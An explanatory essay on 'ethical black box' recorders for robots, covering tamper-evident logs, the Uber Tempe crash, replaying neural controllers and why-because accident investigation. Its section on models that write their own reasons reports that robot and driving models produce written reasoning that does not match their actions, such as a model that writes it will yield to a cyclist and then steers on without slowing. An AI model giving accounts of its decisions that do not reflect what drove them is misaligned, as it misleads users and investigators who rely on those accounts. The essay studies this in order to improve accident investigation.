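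Fernández-Becerra and colleagues saved work by hashing only a sample of messages, which is riskier. In 108 runs of their simulated hospital robot, they sent the hashes to a simulated Ethereum blockchain and varied the share of messages they hashed. Hashing one message in 100 increased message loss by less than 5%, while hashing one in 10 could increase it by more than 30% on topics with around 100 messages a second or more. But at one in 100, a forger could change the other 99 messages without detection. The better approach is to hash every message and save effort on publishing, as White and colleagues did.

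González-Cantón, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Impact of Strengthening the Accountability and Explainability System in Autonomous Robots*, put the protection in the file system, the software that writes files to disk. On two real robots, they installed SealFS, which only lets programs add to a file and authenticates whatever they add. SealFS used a steady 0.6% of the processor. On one robot, the average time to write a piece of audio data rose from 18 to 72 microseconds, which hardly matters. For video it rose from 1.5 to 15.5 milliseconds, nearly half of the 33 milliseconds between images from a camera that takes 30 a second. The paper nevertheless describes the delays as a matter of microseconds and no significant problem.

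A more recent design, *Traceable World State* (Li, 2026), chains updates to a robot's picture of its surroundings, such as "the cup is in the cupboard". Li altered, deleted, swapped or duplicated records in logs from 103 simulated runs of a humanoid robot. The software caught all 412 changes, and the chain increased storage by only 1.72%. But the test did not include a forger who recomputes the later hashes or cuts off the end of the log. Li acknowledges that only an outside copy of the latest hash would expose such a forger.

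Li's software is also slow. It took a median of 894 milliseconds to write 50 records, compared with 6 milliseconds without protection, because it rechecks the entire chain before adding each record. Hashing itself is much faster. *AuditWeave* (2026), a recorder for AI-assisted office and data work, took about 22 microseconds per event, which would be about 1.1 milliseconds for 50.

In the forum thread, the developer of Quaill, a program that checks ROS recordings, describes the most realistic recent test of failures, which used real ROS 2 recording software with a fake robot. In the normal run, all 1,694 links in the chain matched a recorded message, and a free public service had time-stamped the latest hash seven times. After a simulated power cut, the new log began with a note identifying the last link of the interrupted one. But when the developer killed the recorder before it had written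 its first block of data, the file was empty, and the hash chain, which can only reveal that records are missing, could not recover them.

A home robot probably doesn't need a blockchain. The free time stamps gave Quaill's log independent evidence without one. A blockchain is also no better at dating records because, as White and colleagues note, it fixes the order of entries but not their exact time.

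### False and missing data

A hash chain proves at most that nobody has changed a record since the recorder hashed it. If a damaged sensor reports a clear floor while someone is lying on it, the chain will preserve that reading. It will also preserve the zeros from the exoskeleton trial, whichever device had failed. A manufacturer could also write software that logs a more flattering decision than the one the robot made, and the false entry would pass every check of the chain.

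Missing data are just as hard to fix. In the care robot story, the robot's cameras and navigation sensors were producing faulty data, and the log had no entry for the fall, so even a complete, unaltered copy would have given investigators no direct record of it. They would have needed a source that does not depend on the robot's sensors, such as the hub's own log or a motion detector in the flat.

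## Recording decisions and the reasons for them

An ethical black box differs from a car's event data recorder mainly in that it logs decisions and the reasons for them, while the car's recorder stores only what the car did, such as its speed and braking. In the care robot story, wheel data would confirm that the robot wandered about, but only a logged decision, such as "searching for user" or "returning to charger", would show why.

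### Rule-based controllers

Reasons are easiest to log when the controller consists of explicit rules. A small wheeled robot might have a rule to turn left if a sensor on its right reads above 0.2. The programmer can have the same rule write "turn left, obstacle on right" to the log. The draft standard's example, which has a decision code and the reason "obstacle detected", fits this kind of controller.

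Such an entry reliably records why the program turned the robot, because the same condition produced both the turn and the entry. It can still be wrong if a programmer changes the rule but not the message. It also doesn't prove that there was an obstacle, since bright sunlight can affect an infrared sensor. A fuller reason, such as "sensor 6 at 0.23, limit 0.20", would let an investigator check the rule against the reading. The draft allows for this, but Winfield and colleagues made the reason optional, so a manufacturer could comply by recording only codes.

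A decision code stands for the robot's next action, so there may be nothing to log when the robot fails by doing nothing, as when the care robot never raised the alarm. It would help to record important checks even when they lead to no action, for example "fall check: no fall detected, no data from hub". An entry like this would take up very little space and would show whether the robot had missed the fall or had stopped checking for one.

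### Logging an ethical governor

An ethical governor is a module that checks a robot's possible actions against ethical rules. Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech designed the first one, which was for autonomous weapons. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), it was meant to ensure that any use of lethal force was proportional and complied with the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Arkin later adapted the idea for healthcare, in a system that monitors conversations between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver and can intervene with words or gestures.

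In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), Vanderelst and Winfield describe a governor with which a robot repeatedly predicts the outcome of each action open to it, including doing nothing, and evaluates those outcomes against its rules. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* calls for a recorder to log internal states, which for a governor like this would be the options, the predicted outcomes and the evaluations.

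Recording the options a robot rejected can change how investigators interpret an accident. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a design that lets a robot drive into a hole only if every other action would put the human or the robot in the hole, or make the human collide with something. If the log recorded only movements, driving into the hole would look like a fault. Adding the governor's predictions would show that, by the robot's own estimate, it had no better option.

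The care robot in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) already stores much of what a recorder would need. For each possible action, its governor saves the identification numbers of any rules the action would break, and it calculates the effects on the resident's wellbeing and autonomy. One rule forbids the robot to disobey the user, and another requires it to tell a care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the medicine. If a resident does this and orders the robot to keep quiet, the robot has to break one of the two rules. The stored rule numbers would show this conflict, which a log entry reading only "reported to care worker" would leave out.

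*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* goes too far in claiming that such a log would let an investigator discover "exactly why" the robot made an incorrect decision. The log might show that the governor predicted a person would stop walking, but not why the prediction was wrong. It also cannot show whether the rules were good. And the investigator would need to know how the governor reasons, which, according to the paper, some manufacturers are likely to treat as a trade secret.

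This is mostly a plan for future robots. *Machine Ethics*, a survey by Winfield and colleagues, found only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots. But ordinary decisions, such as whether an object is in the way, have already mattered in a fatal accident.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driving itself with Uber's experimental software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, investigated the crash and built this timeline from data that Uber supplied:

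| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Not moving | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane | None |
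| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

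The software detected the woman in good time but never determined that she was crossing the road. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's past positions, but it discarded them whenever the classification changed. Without that history, it usually predicted that the object would stay still. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along her lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

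Uber added the one-second delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. By the end of that second, avoiding the woman would have taken harder braking than Uber's limit allowed. The design did not permit full braking just to make a collision less severe.

The car was travelling at a steady 44 or 45 mph and began to slow about a second and a half before the impact, for a right turn the software had planned at the next junction. From speed and braking data alone, this would have looked like a late reaction to the pedestrian. The car slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph during the second in which the software was suppressing its braking for her.

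Volvo's standard modules recorded only 8 to 15 seconds around the impact. The module that would have logged the car's own collision-avoidance system was empty because Uber's software had switched that system off. The Volvo data agreed with Uber's record of how the car had moved, but the classifications, the most revealing part of the timeline, come only from Uber's own data.

The decision log also covers only the software's part in the crash. A camera in the car showed that the operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. Her phone had been streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact.

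### Controllers with no stated reason

Uber's software worked in stages, and some stages produced named results, such as "bicycle". Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In its simplest form, the network does this through a very large number of calculations, and no line of code means "obstacle on right", so the programmer has nowhere to put the log entry.

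*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* argues that any readable explanation of a sufficiently complex system must be "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie". That seems too pessimistic for accident investigation, because an investigator rarely needs a full account of the calculation. An explanation such as "The robot would have stopped if the lights had been on" is short, useful, testable and possibly true.

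Testing this by running the model again requires a record of everything that went into the decision. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, saves most of this: the settings of the task and the model, the observations the model received, all the random seeds, and both the intended and the measured targets. A random seed is the starting number for a program's random choices, and the same seed normally produces the same choices again. *Labference* can also confirm the form in which an image reached the model after conversion, which matters because cropping or shrinking an image could remove an obstacle that is plainly visible in the original.

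Other projects log additional information that an investigator would need for a more complicated robot. *Recova* (2026) records which controller was active, because its robot can switch from its usual model to one that recovers from failures. *RegenHarness* (2026) gives each mission of a four-legged inspection robot an identifier that links the spoken command to the sensor data and the results.

A recorder can also log the model's confidence, a number for how strongly it favoured one output over another. In the Uber case, confidence scores might have shown whether "vehicle" and "unknown object" were nearly tied while the label kept changing. The scores would need careful interpretation, because a model can give a wrong output a high score.

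The network's intermediate calculations are too bulky to store in full, but an investigator can often recreate them. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) recorded the camera image, the commanded action and the positions of the robot and its target at every step. It then ran three models on the recordings, so that all three received identical inputs, and read their internal states. To do this after an accident, an investigator needs the model itself as well as its version number from the log, so the manufacturer must keep an exact copy of every version it has released.

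A replay needs every image the model used, preferably unaltered, so the draft standard's default of one compressed picture every 10 seconds would not be enough. Ten uncompressed colour images a second, at 640 by 480 pixels, take up about 5.5 gigabytes in 10 minutes, so a recorder could keep the last 10 minutes in full and only some of the older images.

### What a replay can establish

The simplest replay checks the record itself. The logged version of the model should produce the logged movement when an investigator runs it with the logged input and seed. If it doesn't, something in the record is probably wrong or missing, although small differences between processors can also change the result.

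The seed matters because many of these models choose their movements partly at random. The method in *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this randomness to draw several sequences of movements from the same model in the same situation, then simulates each one and carries out the one that best matches the robot's plan. Without the seed, an investigator could still run the model a thousand times and count how often it makes the fatal movement.Evidence of 900 fatal movements would point to a consistent fault, and a single one would suggest very bad luck, but neither would prove what happened on the day.

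An investigator can get closer to the reason for a decision by changing the model's input and seeing whether the decision changes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that changes lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road. If the tree is really the reason, the model should drive straight on when someone edits the tree out of the picture. An investigator could do the same with a shadow, a reflection or a person. The editing itself may confuse the model, so it would be wise to make some irrelevant edits for comparison.

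Replaying recorded data through changed software can show whether a repair would have worked. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the Tempe crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is good evidence, though from Uber's own test, that the recorded data contained enough information to avoid the crash. It is weaker evidence about which repair mattered, because the new version included several changes, such as keeping the history of reclassified objects and dropping the one-second delay.

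A replay of recorded data is reliable only until the new software acts differently from the old. If the new software brakes where the old one didn't, the later sensor readings no longer match the car's position, and the rest has to be simulated. The replay checks in *EmbodiedIntentBench* (2026), a benchmark for mobile robots, are more limited. They reconstruct the timing and outcome of a mission from recorded inputs, but do not independently reproduce what the neural network computed. They can show that a log is consistent, but not that the model would act the same way again.

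### When the model writes its own reasons

Some vision-language-action models write a short explanation or plan before generating a movement. A logger could easily copy this text into the reason field, next to the decision code, but the text may not be what caused the movement. Unlike the reason logged for a rule-based controller, which is the condition that triggered the action, this text is another output of the same network. The model usually generates the movement from the camera image as well as the text, so the image can determine the movement regardless of the text.

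Wu and colleagues trained a robot model that wrote correct plans every time on familiar tasks. Most of its failures came from carrying out plans incorrectly. In one example, the plan was to pick up a tin of soup, but the robot took the cream cheese. If its log contained only the plan, the robot would appear to have picked up the soup.

Foutter and colleagues found similar gaps in driving models. They used another AI model to judge about 20,000 scenes for consistency, from the description of the road through to the planned path. Its judgments mostly agreed with those of human raters. The driving model they started with was consistent throughout in only 27.7% of cases. Training it to predict paths more accurately raised this to 43.4%, and training it for consistency as well raised it to 61.4%.

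They also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 planned a suitable path in 15.4% of them, but in only 4.6% did it also recognise the hazard in its written reasoning and plan a path that matched that reasoning. In one scene it wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down. The test is small and none of the models had trained on AI-generated pictures, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the models drive. They do show that a model can produce a sensible reason or a sensible movement without the other.

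Making the reasons more accurate does not necessarily improve the actions. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) raised the accuracy of a robot arm's written claims about what it was gripping from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the arm's success at its tasks hardly changed. The movements may have depended little on the text, or the arm may have lacked the skill to act on better information. The second explanation would fit what Wu and colleagues found.

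A more direct test is to replace the model's reasoning with a wrong version while keeping the image and the model the same, as *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) does. An investigator with a full record could run this test on the moment of an accident. If the robot still makes the same movement when given the opposite reasoning, the original reasoning probably did not produce it.

The text still belongs in the log, but in a separate field labelled as written by the model. Comparing it with the robot's movements can expose a fault that neither would reveal alone, such as a car that speeds up after its model has written that it should slow down. Agreement between them proves less because, as Foutter and colleagues point out, a model can write a consistent explanation and still compute its action in some other way. The same doubt applies to the reasoning text of language models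 in general.

### Robots that answer "Why did you do that?"

For its proposed explanation function, the draft standard cites a 2020 paper by Vincent Koeman, Louise Dennis and colleagues on a "Why did you do that?" button. Their method keeps a trace of events in the robot's program, finds the ones that led to the action, and turns them into a sentence a user can understand. This is fairly straightforward for a rule-based robot. The program finds the last turn and its logged reason, and the robot says that it turned left because there was something on its right.

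Winfield and colleagues admit that a robot that consulted its own log in this way would break the rule that the recorder must be passive. The rule matters even if the robot only reads out a sentence, because once the controller can read the log, a developer may well find other uses for it. The robot planner in *LogLook* (2026) receives its full execution log at every decision, including each command and what the gripper measured afterwards. This helps it track which steps it has completed, but a false entry could cause the robot's next mistake, and an investigator would have to consider the log as a possible cause of the accident. Such a robot should have a working log for its own use and send a copy to a separate recorder that it cannot read.

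For a robot run by a neural network, the button is riskier. A language model could produce a fluent answer to any "why" question, and the user would have no way to tell whether it was true. It would be safer to report only what the log contains, such as the instruction the robot received and the movement it chose, and to state that the reason is unknown.

Even a true explanation may not help the person who hears it. In the care robot story, the investigators concluded that when the robot asked aloud for help, the woman most likely did not understand what was wrong.

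## From record to cause: how an investigation proceeds

That conclusion went beyond the log, which could show only that the robot had asked for help. Winfield and colleagues, who call the woman Rose, wrote her story to demonstrate a framework for investigating accidents involving social robots. In that framework, the recorder is one of several sources of evidence.

### Questions, stages and evidence

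The framework borrows from aviation, rail and healthcare. Investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it happening again. They gather information, analyse the facts, draw conclusions and, if necessary, put remedies into effect. National agencies may spend months or years investigating a major accident. Airlines and hospitals each carry out hundreds or thousands of quicker investigations a year, many into near misses.

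The evidence includes witness accounts, physical traces, recorder data and background information such as an organisation's rules. Because witnesses can be wrong, Winfield and colleagues want physical evidence to support any causal claim that rests on testimony. Investigators should be equally cautious about the log. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues write in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that investigators should not treat the robot's own account as neutral.

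Investigators also look beyond the part that failed. Many use the "Swiss cheese" model, in which safety depends on layers of defences such as alarms, training and regulation. Each layer has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

### Why-because analysis

To analyse the facts, Winfield and colleagues adopt why-because analysis, a method that Peter Ladkin and others developed at Bielefeld University in Germany. It produces a graph in which each box contains a fact and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Ladkin (2012), in *Root Cause Analysis*, and a flow chart from his research group, RVS, describe the procedure in slightly different ways, but the main steps are these:

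1. Split the evidence into single facts, note the source of each and set presumptions aside.
2. Choose the event that constitutes the accident and put it at the top of the graph. There can be more than one.
3. Find its immediate causes among the facts and check each with the counterfactual test.
4. Do the same for the causes of those causes, and continue down to a level set by an explicit stopping rule.
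5. Check that every effect has enough causes to explain it. If not, look for missing facts or add assumptions, labelled as such.

The counterfactual test asks what would have happened without the supposed cause if everything else had stayed as similar as possible. The cause is a "necessary causal factor" only if the effect would not have occurred without it. The philosopher David Lewis proposed the test in 1973 and credited the idea to David Hume. Accident reports often use it informally. Ruiz-Tagle cites the report on Asiana Flight 214, which implied that adequate pilot training would have prevented the accident.

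To check for missing causes, an investigator considers whether the effect necessarily occurs when all the listed causes are present, as Sanders puts it in *Why-Because Analysis*. Rose fell from a chair she had climbed on. Climbing on it passes the counterfactual test, because she could not have fallen from the chair otherwise, but people stand on chairs every day without falling. The graph therefore also needs her slip, and perhaps the limited mobility that her doctor reported.

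Some of the boxes contain "unevents", things that should have happened but did not. Of the countless things that did not happen in Rose's flat that day, the missing alarm belongs in the graph because calling for help was one of the robot's functions. Unevents are hard to find in a log because a missing entry may mean that nothing happened, that the robot failed to detect something, or that the recorder failed to save it.

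According to Ladkin, a beginner using the group's software can produce a passable first analysis in under two hours, and graphs of airline accidents typically have 30 to 120 boxes. *Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs* (Ladkin, 2005) bases the method's claim to objectivity on the expectation that different teams should reach more or less the same conclusions, apart from differences in the facts they start with. But the conclusions depend heavily on those facts. If nobody had asked Rose's cleaner what she wiped, two careful teams could have agreed on a graph that left the sensor damage unexplained.

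### The evidence in Rose's case

Rose told the investigators that she had climbed on a chair to reach an upper kitchen cupboard, then slipped and fell. She remembered nothing after the fall and did not know where the robot had been. She had not put on her fall alarm bracelet that day. Her neighbour, Barbara, was too shocked to notice the robot. A paramedic had seen it wandering between the living area and the kitchen. Rose's condition suggested that she had been too weak to make the robot hear her from more than two metres away.

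Michelle, a cleaner at the retirement complex, was the last person to see Rose before the fall. She had found Rose cheerful and noticed nothing odd about the robot. She had wiped the whole robot with disinfectant, as the complex required for infection control. Rose's doctor reported that she had arthritis and was becoming more forgetful.

The recorder held 24 hours of data, including the locations of the robot and the people in the flat. The connection to the home hub had failed on and off throughout that time. The log also contained the faulty sensor data and the robot's spoken requests for help, but it had no entry for the fall itself.

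The investigators could have learned some of this without a recorder:

| Finding | Source in the story | Without the recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Rose slipped from a chair | Rose | Same |
| She was not wearing her bracelet | Early enquiries | Same |
| She was too weak to call far | Paramedics | Same |
| The connection had been failing for a day | Recorder | Known only if the hub kept its own log |
| The robot had asked for help | Recorder | Known only if Rose remembered |
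| The robot had not detected the fall | Recorder | Uncertain, because it might have detected the fall but failed to send the alarm |
| The sensors were faulty | Recorder | Tests on the robot might show this, but not when the fault began |
| Disinfectant had probably damaged them | Recorder and cleaner | Possible, with tests and the cleaner's account |

The recorder was most useful for showing how long the trouble had lasted and how the robot had responded. It gave less support to the finding that the robot did not cause the fall, which seems to rest on Rose's memory. The logged locations could have supported her account by placing the robot in another room, but Winfield and colleagues do not report where it was, and its faulty sensors might have made the logged positions unreliable. They also do not explain how the investigators knew when she fell. The investigators would need that time to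 match the fall to a break in the connection.

*What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan to stage an accident based on the earlier version of the story, in which Rose has bruises on her legs. Without the bruises, the investigators have much less reason to suspect a collision. Because the case is invented, it can illustrate the method but cannot show that a recorder helps in practice, so the project went on to stage accidents with real robots.

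### Two accidents and four failed routes

The graph has two accidents at the top, Rose's fall and the robot's failure to raise the alarm. Separating them lets the investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but afterwards failed in one of its main safety functions.

The robot had four ways to learn that Rose needed help, and all of them failed:

- **Her voice:** The robot was too far away to hear her, most likely because it did not know where she was without the hub.
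- **Its own sensors:** Disinfectant had almost certainly damaged them.
- **The sensors around the flat:** Their data reached the robot through the hub.
- **The bracelet:** Rose had forgotten it, and its signal also went through the hub.

Even if the robot had heard Rose or detected her fall, it could not have raised the alarm without the hub.

The counterfactual test shows which apparent causes mattered. If Rose had worn her bracelet and everything else had been the same, its signal would not have reached the robot, so there would still have been no alarm. By this test, forgetting the bracelet did not cause the second accident, even if it seems careless.

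If the connection had held, the sensors around the flat could have reported the fall, and the robot could have called for help. The lost connection therefore passes the test, provided that those sensors could identify a fall without the robot's damaged ones. Winfield and colleagues are slightly unclear about this. They list the two sets of sensors as separate ways to detect a fall, but also describe them as working together.

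The damaged sensors are a harder case. The robot did not detect the fall and had no way to call for help, and either problem alone was enough to prevent an alarm. With working sensors, the robot might have detected the fall, but it still could not have reported it. The sensor damage therefore fails the test, although it was a serious fault.

*An Example of Why-Because Analysis* deals with the same problem in a real crash. In 1993, a Lufthansa A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, hit an earth bank and burned. Two people died. The impact alone would have wrecked the aircraft, so the fire fails the test as a cause of the damage, though it plainly did some. The chapter advises investigators to expect the test to fail when there are several sufficient causes, and to establish the link another way. Hitting the bank passes the test because it caused both the impact damage and the fire. The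 lost connection has much the same role in Rose's case, since it kept information from the robot and stopped the robot from calling out.

Winfield and colleagues describe the reliance on the hub as a set of holes that line up. A single fault could disable most of the robot's four apparent layers of protection.

### From causes to remedies

A why-because graph gives limited guidance on what to change, as Ladkin acknowledges. The investigators in the story made six recommendations, in order of priority. Applying the counterfactual test to these as well shows what each would have done for Rose by itself:

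| Recommendation | Likely effect that day, by itself |
|---|---|
| Give the robot a backup link, such as a mobile phone connection | It could have called for help, but it did not know that Rose had fallen |
| Have the robot report a lost connection to an engineer instead of to Rose | None, because the report needs the backup link |
| Let the hub make an emergency call when someone triggers the bracelet | None, because Rose was not wearing it |
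| Fit more sensitive microphones | It might have heard her, but could not have called for help |
| Remind Rose every day to wear the bracelet | None, because the signal would not have reached the robot |
| Advise the cleaner not to use disinfectant on the robot | It might have detected the fall, but could not have called for help |

None of the six measures would have brought help alone, but several pairs might have. A backup link and a rule to alert an engineer would have given someone up to a day to repair the connection before Rose fell. The recorder contributed most to identifying this pair, because it revealed both the failing connection and the robot's unsuccessful appeals to Rose. The reminder and the hub's emergency call would also work together, and neither depends on the robot's ability to detect a fall.

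The complex required disinfectant to control infection, so following the advice about disinfectant would mean finding another safe way to clean the robot. The recommendations do not mention this. It would also make more sense to address the advice to the complex, since Michelle was following its instructions.

### Learning and blame

The 2020 framework follows aviation in keeping learning separate from blame, although *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* had also presented accountability as an aim. Yet Winkle and colleagues, the same six people who wrote the framework, gave accountability and responsibility as the specific reasons for using the recorder in investigations, also in 2020. The University of Oxford says the recorder is meant both to ensure accountability and to let developers learn from errors.

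Rose's case shows why the separation is useful. Investigators could explain the damaged sensors only because Michelle was willing to describe how she had cleaned the robot. If she had expected to lose her job or face a claim for damages, she might have left out the disinfectant, and the next resident's robot would have developed the same fault. Manufacturers also have a reason to record as little as possible if they expect their logs to be used against them.

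People can also blame the wrong person. Winfield and colleagues cite M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zones" for cases in which human operators take the blame for failures they did not fully control. Rose, who forgot her bracelet, and Michelle, who wiped the sensors, would be easy to blame. Five of the six recommendations instead call for changes to the equipment, as an investigation aimed at learning ought to do.

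But people who have been harmed often want to know who was responsible, and they cannot learn that from a list of repairs. Ladkin points out that some investigations exist mainly to distribute responsibility, and that victims, relatives, lawyers and moral philosophers consider this just as important as prevention. His method can serve either purpose, and Sanders reports its use in criminal and civil cases. Assigning responsibility can also help prevention, because a company that faces no consequences may ignore the recommendations, especially where no regulator is watching.

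Accountability need not mean punishment. Winfield and Jirotka hold that an AI cannot be responsible, so someone has to work out which people are. Webb and colleagues likewise do not see the robot as the moral culprit, and they say the recorder helps to "map out" where responsibility lies. A why-because graph can provide part of that map, but it uses the same kind of arrow for Rose's climb, Michelle's cleaning and the manufacturer's reliance on one hub. Deciding who was at fault also requires judging what each of them knew and could reasonably have done.

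The two aims are compatible if separate teams pursue them, as they do after air crashes. Deciding what the teams may share is harder. The case for confidentiality is strong for interviews like Michelle's but weaker for a log the robot has already recorded, and withholding that log could hurt the people with the least power. Rose's log would help defend her and Michelle by showing that the connection had been failing for a day. How far courts should be able to use such logs is a separate legal question.

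The investigation team that Winfield and colleagues propose is much better suited to learning than to assigning blame. It includes three independent experts, a senior engineer from the robot's manufacturer and a senior manager from the place where the accident happened. In Rose's case, the engineer would come from the company that made the robot depend on the hub, and the manager from the complex that had it disinfected. Both would know things the independent experts needed, but neither should help decide who was at fault.

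## What the staged robot accidents showed

In 2019 Winfield announced that RoboTIPS would stage three accidents, each involving a different use of robots. After a set of online interviews about how witnesses behave, the team ran three investigations and a pilot.

| Exercise | Date | What the team staged | Investigators | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness role-plays | November 2020 | 22 people imagined finding Rose | None | Accounts with gaps, especially about the robot |
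| Care robot, pilot | April 2022 | A fall in a mock flat | Two Oxford researchers | They correctly deduced the robot's role |
| Care robot, full trial | July 2022 | The same kind of accident | Experts in accident investigation and robot safety | They correctly deduced the robot's role |
| Toy robot dog | June 2023 | The investigation only | A team led by Carl Macrae | They found the cause of the robot's misbehaviour |
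| Exoskeleton | February 2024 | A scuffle and a fall in a mock warehouse | Macrae and one other | Low confidence about the scuffle, high confidence about the fall |

Engineers already stage car crashes with dummies, and in 1991 researchers staged industrial robot accidents with a manikin to study the effect on workers' safety training. Winfield and colleagues used real people because a dummy cannot give a witness statement. They believe they were the first in their field to stage the investigation as well as the accident.

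### What witnesses noticed and forgot

The pandemic closed the Bristol laboratory just as the team was ready for its first staged accident, so the work moved online. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes 22 video interviews with people who had no degree in robotics or medicine. Each played Rose's neighbour, a 70-year-old who also has a care robot. A researcher told the story with a series of drawings and, like the game master in a role-playing game, worked out what followed from each choice. When the neighbour found Rose on the floor, participants could do whatever they liked, but Rose's robot replied only that it could not connect to the internet and needed help.

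The story then jumped to the next day, when the manager of the complex asked the neighbour what had happened. Only moments had actually passed, but people left out what they had said to Rose, how they had called for help or what they had seen in her room. Several did not recall the robot speaking or moving closer, even when the interviewer asked. The robot's spoken requests for help were an important clue in Rose's case, so people's failure to recall its speech is a good reason to log everything a robot says aloud.

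The staged accident is weaker evidence about memory than it may seem. The robot was a drawing voiced by the interviewer, which must be easier to forget than a machine that rolls towards you and talks. Webb and colleagues admit that some participants may not have been concentrating, and one or two made jokes when they found Rose. Sixteen of the 22 were 35 or younger, so most were also guessing how a 70-year-old would act.

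How people handled the robot may matter more for the design of a recorder. Seven people tried to diagnose the fault or reconnect the robot, for example by looking for a reset button, while six explicitly declined to try. A bystander could restart a robot well before an investigator arrives. The recorder needs to keep its data through a restart and log the restart itself, or the investigator may mistake the bystander's repair for part of the accident.

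The interviews also show that a staged exercise can steer people's answers. Only two participants said they would check whether Rose's door was unlocked, and several went home to fetch their own robot instead. They knew the study was about robots and may have thought the researchers wanted that answer. The drawings could not show Rose's robot moving back and forth beside her, and only two people suggested that it might have hit her. The interviews helped the team decide what a recorder should capture, but they did not test one, since none of them involved a log.

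### The care robot

Winkle and colleagues published a fairly strict plan in 2020. An actor would play the user, someone who was not a roboticist would play the neighbour, and a healthcare professional would play the paramedic. Investigators from outside the project would get written witness statements and the log, and would have one day to work out what had happened.

The pilot in April 2022 was more improvised. According to Winfield's blog, five colleagues from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory played the victim, neighbour, paramedic, cleaner and manager. All five were men, so the victim's name changed from Rose to Ross. Only the man playing Ross knew the whole scenario. The robot was a Pepper, a child-sized humanoid on wheels. It moved aimlessly around the laboratory's mock flat while Ross lay on the kitchen floor.

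Two Oxford researchers, Lars Kunze and Keri Grieman, inspected the scene, read the log and interviewed all five witnesses. Winfield reports that the researchers correctly deduced the robot's role, although the witnesses were not always reliable, and recommended several changes to how the home operated. He withheld the details because he planned to repeat the accident with new volunteers.

Winfield says that neither investigator knew the circumstances beforehand, but this secrecy had limited value because Rose's story and its solution had been in print since 2020. The overturned chair and the cleaner among the witnesses suggest that the staged version followed the story closely. Both investigators were also familiar with the subject. The project's page of *publications and useful links* includes papers that Kunze wrote with the team and an article by Grieman on investigating robot accidents,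 which came out two weeks before the pilot.

The full trial followed in July. RoboTIPS (2025) describes five volunteers, a Pepper robot with pre-programmed behaviour and two investigators. The investigators again correctly deduced the robot's role, and they gave helpful feedback on using the recorder. The team promised a full report in an open-access journal "soon". More than four years later, the report does not seem to have appeared, and the project's publication page does not list one.

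This is a serious gap, because the care robot is the example proponents use most often to argue for a recorder. Nobody outside the team can check which log entries the investigators relied on, what the witnesses got wrong, or whether the investigators also drew false conclusions before reaching the right one.

### The toy dog

The June 2023 trial in Oxford dealt with psychological harm. In the scenario, a young girl's attachment to her robot dog becomes an addiction and a source of stress. One of several causes is a software virus that changes the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, the team did not act out the harm to the girl. The investigators used witness accounts and a log to determine why the robot had misbehaved.

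The accident was staged, so the team presumably prepared the log for the exercise. That makes the result less impressive, because whoever prepares a log knows which clue it has to contain. The investigators' reported success also concerned the virus, which is the part of the scenario a recorder is best suited to. The child's parents, and perhaps a psychologist, would have to judge whether she had become dependent on the toy dog and whether the toy was to blame. A log could help by showing, for example, that she played with it for six hours a day, but only if it went back far enough to show the habit developing.

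Salvini, Winfield and Jirotka presented a poster, *On the Investigation of Psychological Accidents Involving Social Robots Using Data Recorders*, at a Paris conference in February 2025. It is the project's latest known presentation of its findings, and it came out of this trial or at least shares its subject. No full paper seems to have followed.

### The exoskeleton

After the toy dog trial, the team planned one with bionic prostheses but used an exoskeleton for the arms instead. This trial, on 21 February 2024, is the only one with a detailed published account.

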